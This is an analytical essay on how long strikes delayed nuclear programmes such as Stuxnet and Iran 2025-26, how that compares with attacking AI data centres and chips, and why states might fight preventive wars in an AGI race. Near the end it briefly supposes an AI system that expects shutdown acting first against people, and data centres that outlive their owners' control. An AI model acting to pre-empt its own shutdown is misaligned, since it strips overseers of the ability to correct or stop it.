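The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The United States and Israel have never formally admitted responsibility.

The most common estimate is that Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, based this estimate on IAEA reports showing that Iran had disconnected 984 machines around the end of 2009. But the reports did not include a cause, and this model of centrifuge often broke without sabotage. The number of machines enriching uranium fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to fewer than 4,000 in early 2010, then recovered to about 4,800 by November.

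Estimates of how long the attacks delayed Iran's enrichment program differ. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the evidence of lasting harm was circumstantial, since Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attacks. Production of low-enriched uranium rose between 2009 and 2010, and by late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

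Both views can be partly right, because the growth might have been faster without Stuxnet. But a two-year delay seems unlikely, given that the plant replaced most of its lost capacity within a year. Iran's engineers knew how to build the machines and had spare parts, so they lost little beyond equipment and time. The operation's clearest advantages over an air raid were that it killed nobody and that the inspectors stayed.

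### Iran, 2025 and 2026

*Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 decimated the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and destroyed the metallurgy facilities at Isfahan. Within days, officials disagreed about how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program. The encyclopedia article *2025 United States strikes on Iranian nuclear sites* gives both American officials' estimate of about two years and the findings of a leaked intelligence report.

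| Who assessed the damage in mid-2025 | Claimed effect on Iran's programme |
|---|---|
| President Trump | "Obliterated" |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Set back many years |
| Other US officials | Set back about two years |
| Leaked preliminary report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency | Set back a few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Able to enrich some uranium again within months |

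Some of these estimates are compatible, because getting a few hundred centrifuges running again is much easier than replacing an industry. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Before the second war, the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, also found no evidence of renewed enrichment, though Iran was still working at Pickaxe, a deeply buried site near Natanz. Iran has therefore not recovered as fast as the lowest estimates implied it could. It may have been unable to, or may have held back for fear of another attack.

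Few valuable nuclear targets were left when the second war began in February 2026, according to CSIS. *Israel and the US strike Iran* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that Iran was not enriching uranium at the time, and that the attacks were aimed mainly at military targets, Iran's leaders, and nuclear sites that had survived the 2025 attacks. The new war therefore probably did little to delay enrichment further. An article in War on the Rocks predicted that if the government survived, it would hide and disperse the programme and rebuild it gradually.

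The enriched uranium may be the most important thing that survived the attacks. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military interventions, points out that the 440.9 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium Iran held in June 2025 would be enough for about ten weapons by the agency's standards if enriched further. By the usual measure of enrichment effort, uranium at 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a small hidden plant could finish the job. Destroying thousands of centrifuges therefore delays a government that still has this stock far less than it would delay a new programme.

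In a report of 13 November 2026, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared nuclear material. Inspectors cannot locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that the first figure dates from June 2025 and is not a current inventory, and that a failure to verify does not prove diversion. Some of the uranium may be buried under rubble.

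Iran declared a new enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, but the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit, and they have never inspected it. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in tunnels at Isfahan, but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains uranium.

Before the attacks, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. They visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026, but Iran refuses to let them into the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and its other conditions are met. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks.

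A fair estimate of the delay also has to account for what Iran was doing before the attacks. American intelligence concluded in March 2025 that Iran had no weaponisation programme and would need at least a year to develop the capacity to build a bomb, according to Defense Priorities, a think tank that opposed attacking. If Iran was not going to build a bomb, the attacks took away that option and may have given it a reason to want one. If it was about to start, even a two-year delay could have been valuable. The attackers know much more about what they destroyed than about what Iran is doing now.

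### Why some delays last longer than others

| | Concentration | Expertise | Outside suppliers | Inspection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak | One reactor | Survived and grew | France did not rebuild | Covered declared sites and missed the secret programme |
| Al-Kibar | One reactor | Apparently depended on North Korea | North Korea's role exposed | One visit |
| Stuxnet | One main plant | Survived | Iran built its own centrifuges | Continued |
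| Iran, 2025–26 | Several sites, some deep underground | Mostly survived | Iran needed little help | Almost none |

The raids on Iraq and Syria destroyed their targets because the facilities were concentrated in a few places, but this does not explain why Iraq then redoubled its efforts while Syria apparently stopped. Governments also learn from earlier attacks. Dolzikova (2025), in *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack*, recommends spreading out nuclear installations and building spare capacity, so that an attacker has to hit more targets to achieve the same effect. By 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps had noted that Iran had dispersed its programme and probably had sites unknown to outsiders.

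A state's ability to rebuild its nuclear programme after an attack seems to depend more on expertise than on buildings. Iraq's scientists could start again by a different route, and Iran's had been building centrifuges for decades. In June 2025 Israel tried to remove this expertise by killing more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists. That may slow some specialised work, but Iran has trained thousands of others, who can still use documents written by those killed.

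A programme that depends on foreign suppliers is much easier to delay, provided the suppliers refuse to help again. Both Osirak and al-Kibar fit this explanation. But suppliers can also refuse without an attack, so an attack deserves credit only if it led them to refuse.

The Iraqi programme ended after 1991, when inspectors could go almost anywhere and destroy what they found. Iraq had lost a war and was under UN sanctions, and few countries accept such inspections otherwise. Braut-Hegghammer warns that attacks can drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security, as happened after 1981. She thinks attacks are likely to be counterproductive in the long run unless somebody also deals with the target's reasons for wanting a bomb. Her reading of Iraq is persuasive, but al-Kibar shows that a weak state may give up its programme after an attack.

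### Nuclear plants and data centres

Large data centres are easier targets than Iran's tunnels, and they contain no radioactive material. But many other data centres contain similar chips, and a developer that lost its main site could rent or requisition those sites. Training would then be slower and more expensive, because a run spread over several sites needs fast connections between them.

Chip factories are a narrower bottleneck, because the Taiwanese plants that make most advanced AI chips would take years to replace. Destroying them would delay everyone, including the attacker. But the millions of chips already installed would still work, so a country with a large stock could carry on while its rivals waited for supplies to recover, and it might even increase its lead.

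Trained models have no good nuclear equivalent because they are files that can be copied. Iran has a fixed amount of enriched uranium, and each kilogram can only be in one place. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. If the developer keeps a copy elsewhere, the finished model survives an attack on the data centre. Inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy.

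Methods spread even more easily, through published papers and researchers who change jobs. Bombing could not destroy that knowledge, and killing the researchers would be a crime and would leave their papers in circulation.

A copied model still needs chips to run, however. If a superintelligence needed a huge data centre, destroying the centre would limit what it could do even if a copy of the model survived, but the attack would achieve very little if later methods let the model run on a few machines.

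Dependence on foreign suppliers is the strongest reason to expect a long delay. A country that lost its imported chips could wait years for replacements if the suppliers refused to sell, much as Iraq waited for a French reactor. The United States and China are in a better position because American companies design most of the chips and China makes its own, less advanced ones.

*Attacking the Atom* finds that the attacks that delayed a bomb came well before the threat was imminent. The law supports attacks least at that stage. For AI, the best time to attack would probably be, technically, before the chips were installed or the model existed, when nobody could test whether the model was dangerous. Governments might also pick the wrong project. States have mostly attacked autocratic enemies, and if they chose AI targets the same way, they would spare an equally reckless laboratory in an allied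 country.

### Estimating the delay

Let *f* be the share of a project's capacity that an attack destroys, and *b* the time needed to restore it. If the project keeps working with what is left, and cannot finish before the repairs are complete, the delay is

*f* × *b*.

An attack that destroyed 80 per cent of a company's computing for a year would delay it by 9.6 months. If the attacker knew about only half the computing and destroyed 80 per cent of that half, *f*, the share destroyed, would be 40 per cent and the delay 4.8 months. In 1991 the United States likewise knew about only part of Iraq's nuclear programme, and it could not have known what share it had destroyed until inspectors arrived.

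The formula assumes that the government tries no harder afterwards. Suppose an attack destroys everything, the remaining work would have taken *W* years, and after rebuilding the government works *e* times as fast. The delay is then

*b* − *W*(1 − 1/*e*).

Suppose that rebuilding after an attack takes three years and that the government then works twice as fast. A project that was two years from completion finishes two years late, but one that was ten years away finishes two years early, because the remaining work takes five years instead of ten. These figures are invented, but they show how an early attack that looks like a complete success could bring the danger closer. The general advice to attack early therefore depends on how the target responds. It works if the target gives up, as Syria apparently did, but may backfire if the target redoubles its efforts, as Iraq did.

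For AI, an attacker might estimate *b* from the supply of chips, and could reasonably guess *f* if satellites and spies had found most of the large clusters. Estimating *e* would be harder, because a bombed company might lose its investors, or its government might take over the project and give it far more money and secrecy. Better methods would also speed up the remaining work, and researchers can look for some of them on whatever computers they have left. *W* is the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take, whereas nuclear engineers know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs.

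Even a good estimate of the delay to one project would not measure the delay worldwide. Israel mainly feared an Iraqi bomb, so it wanted to delay Iraq's project. With superintelligence, the second-place developer matters as much as the first. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, an attack that stopped every American project for two years would delay superintelligence by only about six months, unless somebody stopped the Chinese company too.

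## Whether acting alone prevents war or starts it

Stopping both American and Chinese AI projects by force would mean attacking at least one nuclear power. Some supporters of early action argue that a small war now is better than a large war or surrender later. Critics answer that the attack is the most likely way for a large war to begin. Political scientists have long studied the same problem when asking why a state sometimes attacks a rival that is growing stronger.

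### Why a declining state may fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some peaceful bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Its rival may like today's terms but expects worse ones later, because nobody can make the rising state keep its word.

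Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops the idea and emphasises large, rapid shifts in power. A rising state can usually compensate a rival that is losing ground slowly. But if the rival is about to lose nearly everything, no offer today may be large enough. Trager's *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) applies Fearon's point to new technology. If a technology threatens to shift relative power, rivals may attack to stop it.

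Suppose two states dispute a sea route worth 1 unit a year for ten years. The declining state would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only a 10 per cent chance after its rival makes a breakthrough next year. The winner would keep the whole route for the rest of the ten years. If war costs the declining state 1, fighting now is worth

0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

The most the rival can offer this year is the whole route. After that, suppose the declining state gets a share equal to its chance of winning, which is a tenth of the route for nine years. Peace is then worth

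1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9.

The declining state therefore fights, although both states would prefer a bargain. If the rival also loses 1 by fighting, war is worth only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to it. Dividing the route 70:30 for the full ten years would give the two states 7 and 3, so each would be better off by 1. The rival would sign such a deal, but it would gain by breaking it a year later. A war over the remaining nine years would then be worth 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1 to the rival, while keeping the deal would be worth only 0.3 × 9 = 2.7.

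If war costs the declining state 6, fighting is worth only 1 and peace is better. The break-even cost is 5.1.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning falls by just 3 percentage points a year, it can take the whole route this year and still fight next year with a 67 per cent chance of winning. That is worth 1 + 0.67 × 9 − 1 = 6.03, slightly more than fighting now. The same is true in every later year, so the rival can prevent war by conceding the route one year at a time, and nobody has to trust a long-term promise.

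Real governments know much less than the two states in this example, which know the odds exactly and expect one war to settle the dispute for good. The example also leaves out allies, domestic politics and the chance that the rival will collapse by itself. It is most useful for showing which beliefs make war attractive. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the greatest losses from war at which the declining state would still gain by attacking.

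| Assumption | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|
| The original example | 5.1 |
| The sea route stays valuable for 50 years | 29.1 |
| There is an even chance that the rival never gets its new strength, or never uses it to change a 70:30 split | 2.4 |
| An attack only delays the breakthrough by two years, and the rival yields everything until then | 1.8 |
| Good defences keep the declining state's later chance of winning at 60 per cent | 0.6 |

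The figure for delay is probably too high, because a country that has just been bombed is unlikely to concede everything for three years. Most past strikes on nuclear programmes at best delayed them, so advocates of preventive war often overstate what an air raid can achieve.

### Weak targets and nuclear-armed ones

Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 could do little to punish Israel for bombing their reactors. Attacks on such countries resemble the version of the example in which the loss from war is 1. But when the target has nuclear weapons, even a small chance of nuclear war can outweigh what the attacker hopes to gain.

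Suppose a state loses 1 by making a limited strike on a nuclear power, and another 100 if nuclear war follows, which is ten times the whole value of the sea route. If its leaders think the strike has a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the expected loss is 6 and they should stay at peace. If they think the chance is 3 per cent, the expected loss is 4 and the strike looks worthwhile. A government is therefore much harder to deter if it persuades itself that its strike will stay limited.

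*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that a rival of the United States might expect to keep an attack on American AI from escalating if it used hackers or conventional weapons. The paper suggests that having a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, because the rival would expect a milder response.

A coalition enforcing a ban on superintelligence would find it safest to bomb the countries least able to retaliate, not those most likely to build a superintelligence. The burden of the ban would therefore fall more on weak countries than on nuclear-armed ones. Enforcement could also spread nuclear weapons, because a weak country that noticed this would have a new reason to want them, and some of its neighbours might then want them too.

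### How likely is preventive war over AI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, is the fullest study of the question. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence would be more capable, but a state that expected AGI to lead to it quickly would have similar fears about both.

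The study examines four things that affect the pressure to attack: how large, fast and lasting the shift in power will be, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival is inevitable. Leaders may see conflict as inevitable because they expect the rival to start a war or make excessive demands once it is stronger. All four have counterparts in the sea-route example. The rival's expected behaviour is easy to overlook, but it helps explain why Britain did not attack the United States when the United States became the stronger power. British leaders had come to believe that they could live with American dominance.

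After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the study, reached the same conclusion. This conclusion is a reasoned judgement about a technology that nobody has built, so it deserves less weight than a statistical estimate. Even a low probability could be too high if the war were nuclear.

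The danger depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. In *Import AI 430* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the finding that attacks are most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds would rise further if they also expected rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops AGI first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that falls behind has time to catch up. In the example, it would lose 3 points a year rather than 60 at once.

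According to Clark, government advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI may become could frighten them into war, but keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. He notes that most people would prefer to inform them. The risk of doing so depends on what the leaders are told. A leader who thinks AGI will let its owner rule the world has a reason both to race and to attack, while one who thinks it will kill its owner has no reason to race and may hope to convince the rival of the same thing. MIRI's campaign promotes the second belief, but some of its audience may hear only that superintelligence is immensely powerful.

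RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* finds that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure to attack especially strong. The same uncertainty could equally discourage leaders from taking a great risk when they cannot tell how serious the danger is or how soon it will come.

### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is surprising because much of the debate, including the MAIM proposal, concerns the state that is falling behind.

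A country that already has AGI would know that the technology works, and could probably use it to plan an attack and defend itself afterwards. It also faces a commitment problem, because it will lose its advantage when others catch up. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war today and will have a 50 per cent chance once its rival also has AGI. In the ten-year example, it would gain from attacking if its losses from the war were below 3.5. The threshold in the original example was 5.1, so this country has less to gain from fighting. But its AI may reduce its losses from the war by more than the difference between the two thresholds.

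Bostrom thought a superpower able to impose order could stop a fatal technology from spreading. But that superpower would always have a reason to attack anyone who might end its dominance, and it could truthfully say it was protecting humanity. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants one responsible state to reach superintelligence first and then keep the world safe.

### The Manhattan trap

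In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to build AGI is self-defeating. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If both are true, China would understand that an American project threatened its survival and would have good reason to attack before the project was finished.

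According to Katzke and Futerman, a race could avoid this danger in three circumstances. The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The leading country might keep its project secret, but this is unlikely given the project's size. Or the rival might expect to win the race, in which case the leading country cannot be confident of winning.

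Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to accidents too. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would endanger its makers if they lost control of it. They add that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because slower growth would let others keep up. In theory, fast growth is also when the makers are most likely to lose control. Even if they kept control, the system would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

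Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the leading counterargument in 2024. As Rendall and colleagues recount, he argued that the United States should build a healthy lead, use part of it to make AI safe, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. The plan has some appeal, since a country only days ahead would risk losing its lead if it paused. But a larger lead gives China more reason to attack, and Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume it would not.

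Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both show restraint but will race if it expects the other to. The invented payoffs below show what one state gets.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the other state is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If winning the race alone were worth 5, racing would be better whatever the other state did, and both would end up with 1 instead of the 4 from mutual restraint. That is a prisoner's dilemma, the model that RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses to weigh the gains from being first against the shared risks. The disagreement is therefore about the value of winning. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of war, accident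 and tyranny make winning worth less than mutual restraint.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models the rivalry between the United States and China as a game. Mutual sabotage can be an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing course alone, but preemptive strikes make the rivalry less stable. Root finds that a shared existential risk could make cooperation possible. Both governments would have to recognise the risk, however, and a government confident in its own engineers may still assign winning a payoff of 5.

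### Reasons for doubt

The Manhattan trap applies only if both governments believe in it, which Rendall and his co-authors doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme. Since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either going to war over work that looks harmless.

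Other evidence supports them. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that present methods will lead to superintelligence. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. The report also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost.

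Fearon, whose theory explains why such wars might happen, is among the sceptics. According to Rendall and his co-authors, his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the weaker state could still threaten terrible retaliation after its rival's breakthrough, so it would have much less reason to fight beforehand.

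Some of these reasons might not last. Rendall and his co-authors think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be especially likely if the state could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The complacency that keeps the peace today could then vanish in a few weeks, leaving leaders little time to think of alternatives to an attack. Taiwan's chip factories add to the danger because China already claims the island.

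A race could also cause a war that nobody planned as a preventive one. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so two governments may each believe they are stronger. One of them may have secretly disabled some of the other's defences, leaving the victim overconfident. Fearon's theory covers this danger as well, since states that conceal their strength struggle to agree on a fair bargain.

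Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that the ambiguous period before AGI is dangerous and that moving through it faster could make relations more stable. Certainty about each country's capabilities would remove some causes of war. But moving faster would also make the shift in power more sudden, which is what worried Powell. Her argument is strongest if both countries would reach AGI at about the same time.

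### What players do in simulations

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants advise a simulated National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in a scenario called Two Moonshots, players who believed in a first-mover advantage urged more aggressive responses. This fits Burdette and Demelash's account of what drives the danger.

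Players have gone further in a separate game about the AI race. Its developers say in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that governments sometimes take military action when they believe they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. They say this concern has grown over time.

Simulations show that intelligent people can persuade themselves to attack, but they are weak evidence of how often real leaders would. Players are usually told that transformative AI is near, which real governments doubt. Nobody dies if a player miscalculates, and a game that ends in an afternoon leaves little time for slow diplomacy. CNAS wants the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Such an exercise could expose weak plans before anyone relied on them, but if Chinese officials heard about it, they might assume that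 an attack was likely.

### Restraint, reassurance and resilience

A state that fears its rival's breakthrough can try to make itself less vulnerable instead of attacking. Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States protect its AI industry against disruption and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their "Rideout" strategy would prepare the country to survive whatever happens and leave its leaders with as many choices as possible, without trying to win the AI race or slow it.

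In the sea-route example, defences that kept the declining state's later chance of winning at 60 per cent would make peace worth 6.4, compared with 6 for the least damaging war considered there. The great advantage of resilience is that the weaker state does not have to trust anyone. The main difficulty is that no one knows whether defences designed today would work against superintelligence.

Burdette and Demelash also favour resilience, but as a way to discourage attackers, and suggest dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. These would help protect a country that is ahead, but could convince its rival that the last chance to attack is before the new sites open. It would probably be safer for both countries to build defences quietly than for the leading one to start a sudden programme.

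Mazarr would combine resilience with a mutual promise not to attack AI projects. The stronger state can break such a promise, which is the weakness Fearon identified, but good defences make a broken promise less damaging.

The leading state can also try to show that it does not want to dominate others. An aggressive government could say the same, so the state needs to do something that an aggressive government would be reluctant to do, such as admitting foreign inspectors. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the US government is aggressive. If every peaceful government would admit inspectors but only one in five aggressive governments would, then seeing the US admit them should lower China's estimate to about 17 per cent.

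Such signals give information about the current government's aims, but a later government may have different ones. Restraint is more reassuring if it is hard to reverse. For example, the United States could refrain from building systems to track Chinese nuclear submarines, which would leave China able to retaliate no matter who later became president. Rendall and his co-authors mention that AGI itself might help states make binding commitments and monitor arms control. That would address the commitment problem directly, but only after the most dangerous part of the race.

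### Dominance and extinction call for different remedies

A declining state attacks a rising rival because it expects to lose what the rival gains. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, the rival would lose too, so war over a threat to humanity is more likely to come from disagreement about whether the threat is real. Better evidence could prevent such a war even if it didn't change the balance of power.

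Countries that disagree about a danger can sometimes still reach a deal. Suppose a country thinks its project is safe and expects it to bring in $300 billion. A coalition that fears extinction could offer the country $400 billion to stop, and both would consider themselves better off. But the coalition would pay only if it could check that the work had stopped, and other countries might start projects in the hope of similar payments.

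Policies that calm the fear of domination can do little about extinction, or even make it more likely.

| Policy | Effect on fear of domination | Effect on the danger to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual promise not to attack AI projects | Reduces it if both sides trust the promise | Rules out one way to stop a reckless project |
| Strong defences and dispersed data centres | Reduces it | Protects vital services, but makes reckless projects harder to stop |
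| Sharing the most advanced AI with the rival | Reduces it | Creates more places where an accident could happen |
| Limits on dangerous work, with inspections | Reduces it if the limits bind both sides | Reduces it if the limits cover the right work |

Resilience creates the sharpest conflict, because data centres that can survive a foreign attack may also keep running after their owners lose control of the AI inside them. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is a sensible response to a hostile government with powerful AI, but a country could follow it fully while its own companies built an AI that proved fatal. The country would need separate safety rules, including a way to shut down its own hardened data centres.

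Humanity could also face a commitment problem with the AI. Rendall and his co-authors describe a situation in which people fear that a system will gain the upper hand, and the system expects them to shut it down. Each side might have a reason to act first even if both preferred to cooperate. Good relations between Washington and Beijing would not remove that danger, but they would make it easier for the two governments to respond together.

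Katzke and Futerman favour a mutual ban on racing to superintelligence, verified by inspections. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI and largely separate from the economy, conditions under which inspections have worked before. This separation looks doubtful, because the companies closest to superintelligence now sell their models to millions of customers.

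A country can begin safety work without waiting for a treaty. The work that Rendall and his co-authors recommend to the United States requires neither an attack nor any foreign government's consent. They think China does not yet seem bent on a race. If the work slows American companies, they may lose part of their lead, but China will also have less reason to fear a sudden breakthrough.
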